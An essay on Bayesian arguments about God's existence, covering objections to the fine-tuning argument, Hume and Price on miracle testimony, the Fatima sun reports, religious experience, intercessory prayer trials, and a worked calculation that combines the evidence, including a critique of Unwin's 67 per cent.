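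The philosopher Hans Halvorson makes a related objection. He argues that if an urn holds 1 yellow ball and 99 purple ones, the probability of drawing yellow is 0.01, whoever filled the urn. Similarly, he says, the laws of nature fix how probable our universe is, whether or not God is behind them. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, answers that the contents of an urn don't determine how someone draws from it. Suppose the urn is transparent, and our credence is 0.5 that the drawer ignores colour, 0.25 that they want yellow and 0.25 that they want purple. The probability of yellow is then (0.5 × 0.01) + 0.25, or 0.255. If a yellow ball comes out, our credence that the drawer wanted yellow should rise to about 0.98.

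### Spreading belief over an infinite range

Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup raised a mathematical difficulty in 2001, and Mark Colyvan, Jay Garfield and Graham Priest pressed it in 2005. Suppose a constant could have any positive value, and that range is divided into infinitely many intervals of length 1, all equally probable. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but no even spread can do this, because the total is infinite if each interval has a probability above zero and zero if each has a probability of zero.

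The only remaining option seems to be giving every finite range a probability of zero. But then a life-permitting range a billion times wider would be just as improbable, so the narrowness of the actual range would be irrelevant.

Barnes replies that this would stop physicists from testing any theory with adjustable constants. To work out what data such a theory leads us to expect, they must assign probabilities to the values its constants might take. Quantities with units have an upper limit, because present theories break down at the Planck mass, about a fifty-thousandth of a gram, where a particle would be its own black hole. For pure numbers, the probabilities need not be spread evenly, and physicists usually expect values near 1. If a critic rejects this treatment of pure numbers, Barnes can drop the last row of the table, and the estimate is still 1 in 10¹²³.

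This answers the objection that there can be no probabilities, but the probability we get still depends on how we spread belief over the possible values. Hincks (2024), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*, doubts that we know whether the Planck scale is the right ceiling or whether all the values below it are equally probable. If we consider only positive values and spread belief evenly over powers of ten from 10⁻¹²⁰ to 1, the probability that the cosmological constant falls below 10⁻⁹⁰ is 30/120, or one quarter.

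Barnes rejects this spread because zero is an allowed value, so any lowest power of ten is arbitrary. His better reason is that quantum theory adds contributions of about the Planck size, so a tiny total requires large terms to cancel almost perfectly. Fowlie studies a similar cancellation behind the mass scale of the Higgs field. Even when he spreads belief evenly over powers of ten, a theory that needs the cancellation does about 10³² times worse than one that doesn't. But the theory that does better is also a physical theory, so an extremely low likelihood may be a sign that our physics is incomplete. Only the improbability that no better physics would remove can count against naturalism.

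### Whether the inference defeats itself

In *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, the mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman (2015) argues that fine-tuning supports neither design nor many universes. He assumes that a designer would produce life with a probability of at least one half. If D is design and L is life, it follows that P(D) is at most 2 × P(L). He concludes that if life is extremely improbable, design must be too, so the argument for design is self-defeating.

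The inequality is correct, but P(L) is the probability of life averaged over every hypothesis, including design. Supporters of the argument claim only that life is improbable without a designer. Suppose P(D) is 0.1, and the probability of life is 0.5 given design and 10⁻¹³⁶ otherwise. Then P(L) is about 0.05, and P(D) is about twice that, as the inequality allows. Gwiazda's objection to Swinburne failed for a similar reason.

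Landsman also rightly points out that fine-tuning, like Rota's royal flushes, suggests design only if we already regard the outcome as special. But he also claims that the case for a creator would be stronger if every value of the constants permitted life. In that case, life-permitting constants would have a probability of 1 on naturalism, so they could not favour design.

The physicist Sean Carroll objects that the universe is tuned too finely, because its early state was far more orderly than life requires. This suggests a physical cause rather than a creator interested in life. Barnes replies that naturalism doesn't explain the extra order either, so it favors neither view. That is reasonable if the extra order is equally improbable on both views. A theist still has to make that comparison, and would understate the evidence by considering only the general fact that the universe permits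 life.

### Facts that everyone already knows

People knew that the universe permits life without help from physics. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that already known evidence is a problem for Bayesians in general. If a person is already certain of evidence E, then P(E) and P(E|H) are both 1 for every hypothesis H she takes seriously. Every Bayes factor is then 1, so old evidence can never support any hypothesis. The existence of suffering, which is also already known, would have the same problem as evidence.

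One solution is to ask what she would believe if she did not know E. But she must then also set aside everything that implies E, such as the fact that she has a headache, and there may be no single right way to do this. Barnes thinks she needn't imagine not knowing E if her probabilities are epistemic, because epistemic probabilities don't describe anyone's state of mind. A detective, for example, can ask how probable a bloodstain would be if the butler were guilty, even though she already knows the bloodstain is there. Barnes's solution works only if one claim can support another to some degree regardless of what anyone believes.

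The philosopher of science John Roberts proposes a different repair. He treats the existence of life as background knowledge and counts as evidence only physicists' discovery that life needs constants within narrow ranges. Garber's proposal about learning what a theory entails is similar in spirit. Invented numbers can illustrate how this method relates to the others. Suppose the laws are either strict, so that one setting of the constants in a thousand permits life, or lax, so that half of them do. Each kind has a probability of 0.5 on both theism and naturalism. Suppose also that a God would choose a life-permitting setting half the time.

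| | Strict laws and life permitted | Lax laws and life permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Theism | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Naturalism | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

The fact that life is permitted has a probability of 0.5 on theism and 0.2505 on naturalism, which favours theism by a factor of about 2. Given that life is permitted, the probability that the laws are strict is 0.5 on theism and about 0.002 on naturalism, a factor of about 250. Multiplying the two factors gives 500, the same result as comparing the probabilities of both facts together, 0.25 and 0.0005. Roberts's method therefore leaves out only the small factor of 2 from life itself.

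The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2010 that we have no more reason to expect strict laws from a designer than from blind nature. The example already allows for this by giving strict laws a probability of 0.5 on both views. Landsman goes further and thinks a kind creator would prefer laws that were robust for life. If a God would choose strict laws only one time in twenty, the first number in the table falls to 0.025 and the total factor falls from 500 to 50.

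### Laws that a God would not need

Michael Ikeda and the astronomer Bill Jefferys argue that, given that life exists, finding that the laws of nature are friendly to life cannot count against naturalism and may count for it. On naturalism, life can exist only if the laws are friendly to it, so the existence of life makes friendly laws certain. On theism, friendly laws may be less than certain, because a powerful enough God could keep creatures alive under hostile laws. Ikeda and Jefferys add that creationists who say that natural laws could not have produced some organism are treating unfriendly laws as evidence for God. By conservation of expected evidence, those creationists cannot also treat friendly laws as evidence for God.

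The theorem is sound, but it applies only after the existence of life has been counted as evidence. Suppose life has a probability of 0.5 on theism and 0.001 on naturalism, and that a God who made life would use friendly laws 80 per cent of the time. The existence of life then favours theism by a factor of 500, and the friendliness of the laws, given life, favours naturalism by a factor of 1.25. Together they favour theism by a factor of 400. Nygaard (2019), in *Fine-Tuning and Probability*, also judges the theorem to be of little use.

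Ikeda and Jefferys would reply that everyone who reasons about this is alive, so anyone's starting odds must already take life into account. That is a fair warning to someone who arrived at "fifty-fifty" by looking at the world around her, because she would count life twice if she then treated it as new evidence. It does not apply to a prior based only on what the hypotheses claim.

### The firing squad

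Sober has a different reason for discounting life as evidence. In an example he takes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, someone nets fish from a lake and finds that all of them are more than ten inches long. But the net has ten-inch holes, so it would bring up only long fish from any lake, and the catch is no evidence about whether this lake has short ones. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Sober argues that our evidence about the constants is like the catch, because we could never have observed constants that ruled us out.

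Leslie's firing squad case suggests that this reasoning is flawed. Twelve marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. If each marksman independently misses by accident one time in ten, the chance of twelve accidental misses is one in 10¹². Suppose the prisoner had thought there was one chance in a million that they had agreed to spare him. After they all miss, the odds are about a million to one in favour of an agreement. He would be foolish to reason that he should not be surprised to be alive because he could not have observed his own death.

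Sober at first accepted that the prisoner's survival would give a bystander evidence about the marksmen but gave the prisoner none. Weisberg argued in 2005 that this view rests on a confusion about what to treat as background. The fisherman should treat the holes in the net as background, because they are the same whatever is in the lake. The prisoner should not treat his being alive to observe anything as background, because it depends on what the marksmen intended. If he does, he ignores the fact that distinguishes the hypotheses.

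Someone who sides with Sober can point out that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have set his credences then, whereas nobody was waiting to see whether the universe would permit life. This difference matters if something counts as evidence only when we learn it after setting our credences. If the proposed solutions to the problem of old evidence work, the difference doesn't matter, and our existence can favour a hypothesis that made it more probable.

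### Many universes

Naturalists can also accept that a life-permitting universe is improbable and propose that there are very many universes with different constants. Life then appears in the few that suit it, which is where living things find themselves. The idea has some independent support. Many cosmologists think that the early universe went through a burst of very rapid expansion, called inflation, which would explain why it is so smooth. Hincks explains that in typical versions of the theory this expansion always continues somewhere, and ordinary regions like ours form as separate pockets within it.

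The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that inferring many universes from fine-tuning commits the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler commits this fallacy when he sees someone roll a double six and concludes that there must have been many earlier rolls. The chance that this roll would be a double six was 1/36 however many came before it. Roger White and others argue that many universes likewise make it more probable that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. Barnes (2017), in *Testing the Multiverse*, illustrates the difference with a poker player, Alice, who deals herself five royal flushes in a row. In a large enough universe someone will do that honestly, but that doesn't make Alice any less likely to have cheated.

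A change to the casino story shows why others disagree. Suppose the gambler is asleep, and a porter wakes her only if someone rolls a double six. Her chance of waking is 1/36 if there is one roll and about 0.94 if there are a hundred. Waking to see a double six is therefore evidence for a hundred rolls over one, by a factor of about 34. The philosopher Darren Bradley models the multiverse in this way, with an urn and a procedure that can draw only life-permitting universes. Landsman replies that the right model has a separate urn for each universe, and that what happens in the others makes no difference to ours.

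The dispute between White and Bradley depends on whether we would have existed in whichever universe happened to permit life, just as the sleeper would have been woken for any double six. If "we" means these particular people, made of this matter, then perhaps we could have existed only in this universe, and White is right. Bradley is right if the evidence is only that some observers find themselves in a life-permitting universe. The design hypothesis avoids the problem because a designer would affect the constants of each universe he made, whereas other universes have no effect on ours.

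Even if the inference is legitimate, a multiverse theory must predict what its observers would see. Barnes multiplies the probability that there are any observers by the share of them who would find constants like ours. That share could be tiny, because in some theories random fluctuations produce isolated observers, known as Boltzmann brains, who could far outnumber creatures that evolved on planets. In an infinite multiverse, it is also unclear how to calculate the share.

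The reasoner can include all of this in her likelihood on naturalism. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.2 to a multiverse if naturalism is true, 0.5 to the inference being legitimate, and 0.5 to the multiverse's observers mostly seeing constants like ours. Multiplying these gives 0.05. If a life-permitting universe has a probability of 0.5 on theism, fine-tuning favours theism over naturalism by a factor of about 10. If she thinks Hacking is right and relies only on the 0.001 from possible deeper laws, the factor is about 500. Both results are almost the same whether the chance of life in a single universe is 1 in 10²⁰ or 1 in 10¹³⁶.

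## Weighing religious experience, miracle reports and prayer trials

A God could have set the constants of nature and done nothing since. Miracles, religious experiences and answered prayers would be evidence of a God who also acts in the world and communicates with people. They are harder to weigh, since most people know of them only through other people's reports. A reasoner has to estimate how probable the event is and how probable the report would be if the event had not happened.

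### Hume's argument

In "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume defined a miracle as a breach of a law of nature by a deity or some other invisible agent. We believe in laws of nature because uniform experience supports them, so the same experience counts against any miracle. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

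A miracle report makes the event more likely than not only if the report's Bayes factor is larger than the prior odds against the event. Suppose a woman hears that a dead man in her town has come back to life, and she starts with odds of a million to 1 against it. She thinks the witness would certainly report it if it had happened, and would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it if it had not. The Bayes factor is 10,000, so the odds against the event fall to 100 to 1. She should still think the witness is mistaken or lying, although he is a very good witness.

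This rule does not imply that testimony can never be strong enough. John Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993), argues that the Bayesian form clarifies Hume's argument but does not support his claim that no testimony can establish a miracle. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls the attack in Earman's later book, *Hume's Abject Failure*, "abusive and merciless" and defends much of Hume's essay. Much of the dispute is about what Hume meant. If he meant that experience gives a miracle a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could change it, and he assumed his conclusion. If he meant only that the probability is very low, he still needed to show that false reports of miracles are common enough to outweigh the true ones. He argued for this by claiming that people love marvels, that believers lie for a good cause, and that the witnesses have never been numerous and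 educated enough.

The prior for a miracle also depends on the credence in God that the miracle is supposed to help settle. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in God, who thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that God would raise this particular man, has a prior of at least 1 in 50,000. A convinced naturalist's prior is far lower. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Fatima Sun Miracle*, Scott Alexander warns against the circular reasoning of rejecting every miracle because there is no God, then citing the lack of miracles as evidence that there is no God. Each step may be reasonable once, but someone who repeats them counts the same evidence repeatedly.

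### Price's newspaper

Richard Price pointed out that we believe reports of very improbable events every day. We believe a newspaper when it prints the winning number in a lottery, although the odds against that number were enormous. In a modern version of the argument, the philosopher Victor Reppert argues that if we disbelieved every report of an event less probable than a newspaper error, we could never believe a newspaper's report that someone had won the lottery.

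Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper misprints the winning number one time in a hundred, with every wrong number equally likely. If ticket 417,203 won, the probability that the newspaper prints that number is 0.99. If another ticket won, the newspaper would have to make a mistake and print 417,203 rather than any of the other 999,998 wrong numbers, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. The Bayes factor is therefore about 99 million, and the credence that 417,203 won rises from one in a million to 0.99.

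This result assumes that errors are spread evenly over all the wrong numbers. Suppose instead that the paper reports that its own editor has won, and that he would print this falsely one time in a hundred. The Bayes factor is then only 99, and the credence that he won is about one in 10,000. False miracle reports are more like the editor's announcement than a misprint, because people who exaggerate or deceive tend to report the same few kinds of miracle, such as healings and visions.

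*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025) examines whether the lottery is a good analogy for testimony to miracles. It quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that someone who does not already believe in God will always find error or an unrecognised natural cause much more likely than a miracle. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses Mackie's related point that we may have independent evidence that a type of event is not "on the cards". Some ticket had to win the lottery, but nothing guarantees that any dead person will ever rise. Price showed that a low prior is not enough to defeat a report, but a reasoner must still estimate how often people make false reports of this kind.

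### Many witnesses

Earman's main result is that enough independent witnesses can establish a miracle that is too improbable for any one of them to establish alone, even if none of them is highly reliable (Apologetics 315, *Book Review*, 2013). The mathematician Charles Babbage made a similar calculation against Hume in 1837.

Suppose the prior is one in a billion. Each witness has a 0.8 probability of reporting the miracle if it happened and a 0.2 probability of reporting it if it did not. These witnesses are unreliable, so each report has a Bayes factor of only 4. But fifteen reports have a combined Bayes factor of 4¹⁵, or just over a billion, which brings the odds to about even. Twenty bring the odds to about 1,100 to 1 in favour.

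The calculation fails if a single cause could produce all the reports. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a rumour or an optical illusion would lead every witness to report a miracle that never happened. The probability of the reports if there was no miracle is at least 0.001. Since their probability if there was a miracle cannot be more than 1, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1,000, whether there are twenty witnesses or 70,000. A prior of one in a billion can rise to about one in a million at most.

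More witnesses of the same kind will not raise that limit. A better investigation might, if it showed that the witnesses had no contact with one another or that some of them were not expecting what they reported. Similarly, historians do not treat the Gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke as three independent reports, since most scholars think Matthew and Luke drew on Mark.

### The sun at Fatima

The reports from Fatima, in Portugal, are a good test because there are so many of them. In 1917 three children said that the Virgin Mary had appeared to them and would return on the 13th of each month, with a great miracle in October. About 70,000 people came on 13 October. It had rained all morning, but around noon the clouds parted, and many in the crowd saw a pale sun that they could look at without pain. They said it spun, threw coloured light over the people and the fields, and three times seemed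 to fall towards the earth, all within about ten minutes.

Ethan Muse, a blogger who defends Catholicism by appeal to miracles, argued for a supernatural explanation in 2025, and Alexander replied. About 150 witness accounts survive, and Alexander traced about sixty to their sources. Sixteen accounts came from a parish inquiry that began within days. Some witnesses were doctors or lawyers, and one was a reporter for the anticlerical newspaper *O Século*. Alexander found about five people who saw, or may have seen, nothing unusual, and he guessed that more than 90 per cent of the crowd saw something. But few accounts include every part of the story, witnesses disagree about the colours, and many do not mention the sun falling, which they would hardly have forgotten.

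Alexander found problems with each of the usual natural explanations. Dust storms, ice crystals and meteors do not match the descriptions, and such a rare event happening on the day the children had named would be a remarkable coincidence. He found no confirmed case of a crowd of thousands sharing a vivid hallucination. Afterimages, the coloured spots people see after looking at a bright light, seemed too weak. The physicist August Meessen stared at the sun in 2002 and saw a grey disc with a bright rim, then changing colours, but no spinning or falling.

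The best evidence for a natural cause came from other places where crowds reported similar sights: Ghiaie in Italy in 1944, Heroldsbach in Germany in 1949, Lubbock in Texas in 1988 and Benin City in Nigeria in 2017. At Lubbock, a pilgrim collected statements from 247 people, 186 of whom said they had seen the sun spin. In most of these cases the sun shone through thinning clouds after rain. Alexander proposed that staring at a veiled sun can produce an unfamiliar illusion, and that people who expect a miracle see it much more readily. He also found that Domingos Pinto Coelho, a lawyer who described the miracle in a Catholic newspaper, wrote in the same article that he later saw the same colours and rotation in an ordinary half-clouded sun.

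Muse replied on his blog, Motiva Credibilitatis, that this explanation is inconsistent. Clouds would have to dim the midday sun by a factor of about 100,000 to make it comfortable to look at, and a light that dim should not overload the eye and cause illusions. Some witnesses saw colours on the people around them without having looked at the sun. Others reported the event from villages miles away, and one woman described people who had seen the sun rotate at a beach 160 km to the north. Many people said that their soaked clothes had dried within minutes. Muse also relied on the philosopher Philippe Dalleur, who argued from shadows in a photograph that the light came from a lower point in the sky than the sun. Muse noted that Coelho had described himself as playing devil's advocate.

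In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima*, Alexander published accounts from readers who had stared at the sun as children and remembered silvery discs, changing colours and spinning. Several had never heard of Fatima. He then went to Medjugorje, a Bosnian pilgrimage town where visitors often report sun miracles. *Waiting For The Miracle* (2026) describes how his wife looked at the evening sun through thin cloud and told him it had become a disc that was painless to look at, changing colour and pulsing. Alexander, standing beside her, saw nothing he would call a miracle. After about thirty seconds it stopped, and she had a large white spot in her vision for a few minutes. A week or two later she saw it again at home in California.

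Her experience weakens Muse's main argument, because her eyes were comfortable while she looked and overstrained afterwards. But it is only one person's experience, and the evening sun is much weaker than the sun at noon. Alexander now thinks the miracle was "basically afterimages and eye damage". He admits that he cannot properly explain the spinning, that he finds it strange no witness mentioned an afterimage, and that he has to explain the dry clothes by saying excited witnesses are unreliable. His theory explains the distant reports better than Muse's does. A huge light in the sky should have alarmed whole towns, but if the effect occurs in the eye, we would expect reports only from the few people who were staring at the sun.

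The witnesses were not independent, because they saw the same sky, shared the same expectation, and were there when somebody shouted and pointed. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 0.1 to the clouds being suitable that day, and 0.2 to such a crowd reporting roughly what it did if they were. The probability of the reports without a miracle is then 0.02, so the Bayes factor in favour of a miracle is at most 50. The dry clothes and the photograph could raise that figure, but only if she trusts them.

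### From a strange event to a particular God

Even if something unexplained happened at Fatima, it would not follow that the Catholic God caused it. Muse's critics include theists such as Adelstein, who writes in *Are The Fatima Children Unprecedented?*, published in Bentham's Newsletter, that the case for a miracle "seems to crumble the more you look at it". One of Alexander's readers, an Orthodox Christian, accepts many miracles but argues that Fatima could raise the probability of the supernatural without raising that of Catholicism by as much, and allows that demons may cause some such events.

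Hume similarly argued that a miracle supporting one religion counts against its rivals. The sun reports illustrate this. At Necedah, Wisconsin, in 1950, people reported seeing the sun spin at the invitation of a woman who also claimed to have met George Washington, and the Catholic Church condemned her visions. Another report came from a Buddhist temple, although a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the sun did not seem to fall in that case.

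Suppose, for illustration, that a person assigns credences of 0.05 to a God who endorses Catholicism, 0.25 to some other god or spirit, and 0.70 to no supernatural agent. She gives the Fatima reports likelihoods of 0.2, 0.04 and 0.02 on these hypotheses, respectively. Given the Fatima reports, she gives similar reports elsewhere, including those at condemned sites, likelihoods of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The last figure is high because an illusion that misled one crowd should mislead others.

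| Hypothesis | Before | After Fatima | After the similar reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A God who endorses Catholicism | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Another god or spirit | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| No supernatural agent | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The second set of reports almost cancels the first. The columnist Ross Douthat, a Catholic, objects that a real miracle would probably inspire enthusiastic imitations, so these reports are not so surprising on his view. If she accepts this and raises the 0.1 to 0.4, her final figure for Catholicism is 0.21. Whether Fatima is good evidence for Catholicism therefore depends heavily on how one explains the other cases.

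Muse explains them by suggesting that God used different methods in different places. The light at Ghiaie, for example, may have faced east, so that people in Milan could not see it. This is possible, but he has no independent reason to expect it, and each such detail lowers the prior of his hypothesis. Ontalogia's *Against Muse’s Miracles* argues that Muse's views on miracles and on divine hiddenness do not fit together well. If God gave 70,000 people in Portugal a spectacular sign, it is harder to claim that he has a general reason for not making himself obvious to honest seekers.

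### Swinburne's principle of credulity

Religious experiences are more common than public miracles. In a 1976 British survey, about a third of adults said they had been aware of, or influenced by, a presence or power different from their everyday selves. In Swinburne's case for theism, the other evidence brings the probability that God exists to about one half, and testimony to such experiences raises it above that.

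Swinburne relies on the principle of credulity, which holds that if it seems to someone that a thing is present, it probably is, unless there is a special reason to doubt it. Without some such principle, he argues, we could not trust our senses, because any test of them would depend on other experiences. He adds a principle of testimony, that other people's experiences are probably as they report them. Special reasons for doubt include drugs, a poor record in similar cases, and strong evidence that the thing was not there. Swinburne thinks that critics can rarely give such a reason in the case of God. He argues that to show God was not there, they would have to show that he very probably does not exist. He also argues that they cannot dismiss an experience by finding its cause in the brain, because God, if he exists, sustains all natural causes.

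The principle does not specify how strong the evidence is. Suppose a man in a crowd in Tokyo thinks he sees an old school friend. The prior probability that the friend is there is one in 100,000. He has a 0.9 probability of thinking he sees the friend if the friend is there, and a 0.001 probability if the friend is not. The Bayes factor is 900, but the probability that he is right is still only about 0.009. Swinburne can count the low prior as a special reason for doubt, but then the principle adds nothing to the ordinary Bayesian calculation. Someone who starts with a low credence in God can likewise count it as a special reason to doubt a religious experience.

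Even if Swinburne is right that the other evidence brings the probability of theism to one half, he still has to show that religious experiences are more probable with a God than without one. Naturalists say such experiences would be common without a God, because human minds readily detect agents, and because grief, fasting, meditation and some brain disorders can produce a sense of presence. If the probability of widespread religious experience is 0.8 on theism and 0.4 on naturalism, the Bayes factor is 2, which raises a credence in theism of 0.5 to 0.67 but a credence of 0.05 only to about 0.10.

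Having the experience oneself makes less difference than people often assume. Before their trip to Medjugorje, Alexander told his wife that he would have to become a Catholic if he clearly saw the sun spin. She replied that he already knew hundreds of people had seen it, so his own experience would only raise the number from about 500 to 501. Seeing it himself would rule out that the witnesses had lied or exaggerated, but not that they had all shared an illusion. Someone who already believes the witnesses are sincere should therefore change her mind only a little when she has the same experience.

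### Experiences that conflict

Christians report meeting Jesus or Mary, and Hindus report visions of Krishna. Some Advaita Hindu mystics experience no distinction between themselves and the absolute, so there is no separate person to meet. If ten equally large groups have experiences that contradict one another about who or what they encountered, at most one group can be right about that. Without other evidence, a member of one group has no reason to give her own experience more than a 0.1 probability of being accurate on this point.

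Swinburne replies that people describe their experiences in the religious vocabulary they know, and that God may be known under several names. Where descriptions conflict, he thinks believers should claim something less specific, such as that they met a supernatural being. This keeps some of the evidence, but that evidence gives less support to omni-theism and more to a broad range of religious views, including ones without a personal God.

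The distribution of religious experiences is also evidence, and Draper treats it as a further case of understated evidence. On naturalism, we would expect people mostly to experience the gods of their own culture. A God who wanted people to know him might allow this, but we would expect more agreement. Suppose that, given widespread religious experience, this pattern has a probability of 0.8 on naturalism and 0.3 on theism. The earlier factor of 2 then falls to 0.75, and the combined evidence slightly favours naturalism. If a theist can justify raising the 0.3 to 0.6 by arguing that God prefers to work through existing cultures, the factor is 1.5. These probabilities are guesses, but religious experience does not settle the matter in either case.

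### Trials of prayer

Trials of prayer avoid many of the problems with testimony because researchers decide in advance what they will count. The largest trial of prayer for heart surgery patients is the Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP), which Herbert Benson and colleagues published in 2006. Intercessory prayer is prayer on behalf of someone else. The researchers randomly assigned 1,802 coronary bypass patients at six American hospitals to three groups. Members of three Christian organizations prayed for the patients in two of these groups for 14 days, starting the night before surgery. They knew only each patient's first name and last initial, and they asked for a quick, healthy recovery without complications.

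| Patients | What the researchers told them | Did the groups pray for them? | Complications within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604 | They might or might not receive prayer | Yes | 52% |
| 597 | They might or might not receive prayer | No | 51% |
| 601 | They would receive prayer | Yes | 59% |

Comparing the first two groups gives the fairest test, because patients in both groups didn't know whether anyone was praying for them. Their results were almost the same. The third group did worse, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the news that strangers were praying for them made some patients anxious. Deaths and major complications were similar in all three groups.

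The trial is strong evidence against a large effect of prayer but almost no evidence against a small one. By a standard approximation, the observed difference between the first two groups is about 1,800 times more probable if prayer has no effect than if God reduces complications by ten percentage points when strangers pray. If the reduction is two percentage points, the result favours no effect by less than 2 to 1.

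The trial also had no group that went without prayer. Most patients expected friends or relatives to pray for them, so the trial tested the effect of adding strangers' prayers to whatever prayer patients already had. It did not test for a God who answers according to what each person needs, who gives comfort rather than cures, or who will not take part in experiments. For the last possibility, many Christians and Jews would cite the biblical command not to put God to the test.

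The trial should therefore change a person's credence in theism only to the extent that she expected God to produce measurable results. Suppose her credence in theism is 0.5, and she thinks that if God exists, there is a 0.1 probability that he would have cut complications by ten points. If she otherwise expects the same result on theism as on naturalism, the observed result is about 0.9 times as likely on theism as on naturalism, and her credence falls to about 0.47. Someone who was confident that God heals patients whenever people pray for them should lower her credence much more.

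A believer cannot leave STEP out just because it found no benefit from prayer. In 1988 the cardiologist Randolph Byrd reported better results for heart patients in San Francisco who received intercessory prayer. If she took Byrd's trial as evidence for God, she must, by conservation of expected evidence, count STEP as evidence against God.

In 2009 Leanne Roberts and colleagues reviewed ten trials of intercessory prayer, with 7,646 patients, for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found no clear effect on deaths and concluded that the evidence did not support a recommendation for or against such prayer. They advised against further trials and said they would rather see the money spent on other questions in health care.

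One of the ten was a 2001 trial by Leonard Leibovici, who had someone pray for a randomly chosen half of 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections, four to ten years after their hospital stays. The patients prayed for had shorter stays and fevers than the rest. By the usual statistical standard, this showed that prayer can change the past. But the probability of such a result by chance was about one in a hundred, which is far too high to establish a claim with so low a prior. Leibovici later explained that he had meant the trial as a warning against testing hypotheses that make no scientific sense.

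## Combining the evidence in one calculation

Separate estimates for suffering, fine-tuning, religious experience and the rest do not yet amount to a credence in God. A person can combine them in five steps:

1. List the hypotheses and give them priors that add up to 1.
2. Put the items of evidence in some order.
3. Estimate how probable each item is on each hypothesis, supposing that the hypothesis and all the earlier items are true.
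4. For each hypothesis, multiply the prior by all its likelihoods.
5. Add up the products and divide each one by the total.

The last step, called normalizing, must cover every hypothesis on the list. She can do it once at the end or after each item of evidence, and the result will be the same.

### A worked example

The person from the earlier example, who gives 0.10 to theism, 0.60 to naturalism and 0.30 to a non-moral designer, first counts a life-permitting universe and then the suffering we observe. All her numbers are invented, and a complete calculation would also include consciousness, hiddenness, religious experience and other evidence.

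| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a life-permitting universe | Credence so far | Likelihood of the suffering, given such a universe | Final credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Naturalism | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Non-moral designer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods of a life-permitting universe gives 0.05, 0.006 and 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 0.206, gives the credences after this evidence alone. Multiplying the same three products by the likelihoods of suffering gives 0.001, 0.0024 and 0.03, and dividing each by their total, 0.0334, gives the final credences.

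Theism falls from 0.10 to 0.03, although the evidence as a whole favours it over naturalism, because the same evidence favours the designer over theism by 10 to 1. The universe favours theism over naturalism by a factor of 50 and the suffering favours naturalism by a factor of 20, so together they favour theism by a factor of 2.5. If she had never thought of the designer, her priors would have been 0.14 for theism and 0.86 for naturalism, and the same evidence would have raised theism to 0.29. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but 0.29 is the probability of theism given that either theism or naturalism is true.

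If she decides that a prior of 0.30 was too high for the designer, cuts it to 0.03 and gives the difference to naturalism, theism ends at 0.13, slightly above where it began. Whether her evidence helps theism therefore depends on the prior she gives the designer, a hypothesis that many people would not think to list. She has also given the catch-all no credence, so all these results assume that one of her three hypotheses is true.

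The likelihood of suffering on theism matters just as much. With her original priors, theism's final probability is above 0.10 if she raises that likelihood from 0.02 to anything over about 0.07, which a good theodicy might persuade her to do. If she allows any likelihood from 0 to 1, theism's final probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.61, a range of the kind Climenhaga derived.

The order of the items doesn't matter as long as the likelihoods match it. Suffering can't occur in a universe without life, so if she counted it first, its likelihoods would have to include the improbability of life. They would be 0.01 on theism, 0.004 on naturalism and 0.1 on the designer. Given suffering, a life-permitting universe is certain on all three hypotheses, so it would add nothing. If she forgot this and counted the universe again at 0.5, 0.01 and 0.5, she would count the improbability of life against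 naturalism twice, and naturalism would end at about 0.002 instead of 0.07.

### How Stephen Unwin got 67 per cent

In *The Probability of God* (2003), the risk consultant Stephen Unwin did a calculation of this type. He started with a 50 per cent probability that God exists, to represent complete ignorance, and considered six facts. He gave each fact a factor of 10, 2, 1, 0.5 or 0.1, according to how much more or less probable he thought it was if God exists than if God does not. In *God's Number Is Up*, Shermer (2004) redid the calculation as a sceptic, and a believer redid it in an article for First Things.

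| Fact | Unwin's factor | Unwin's running result | Shermer's factor | First Things factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise goodness | 10 | 91% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Moral evil | 0.5 | 83% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Natural evil | 0.1 | 33% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Apparently answered prayers | 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Miracles that break natural laws | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Religious experiences | 2 | 67% | 0.1 | 2 |
| All six multiplied | 2 | | 0.00025 | 80 |

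Most of Unwin's factors cancel one another. The 10 for goodness cancels the 0.1 for natural evil, the 0.5 for moral evil cancels the 2 for prayers, and the 1 changes nothing. The remaining factor of 2, for religious experience, takes even odds to 2 to 1, so he would have reached the same 67 per cent from religious experience alone.

The result is also very sensitive to Unwin's choices. Moving one factor to the next value on his scale can lower it to 29 per cent or raise it to 91 per cent, and moving two factors by one place each can give results from 7 to 98 per cent. The prior matters too. Drew Thomas, who reviewed the book on a Harvard statistics blog, reports that Unwin's own factors give 18 per cent from a prior of 10 per cent, and 86 per cent from a prior of 75 per cent.

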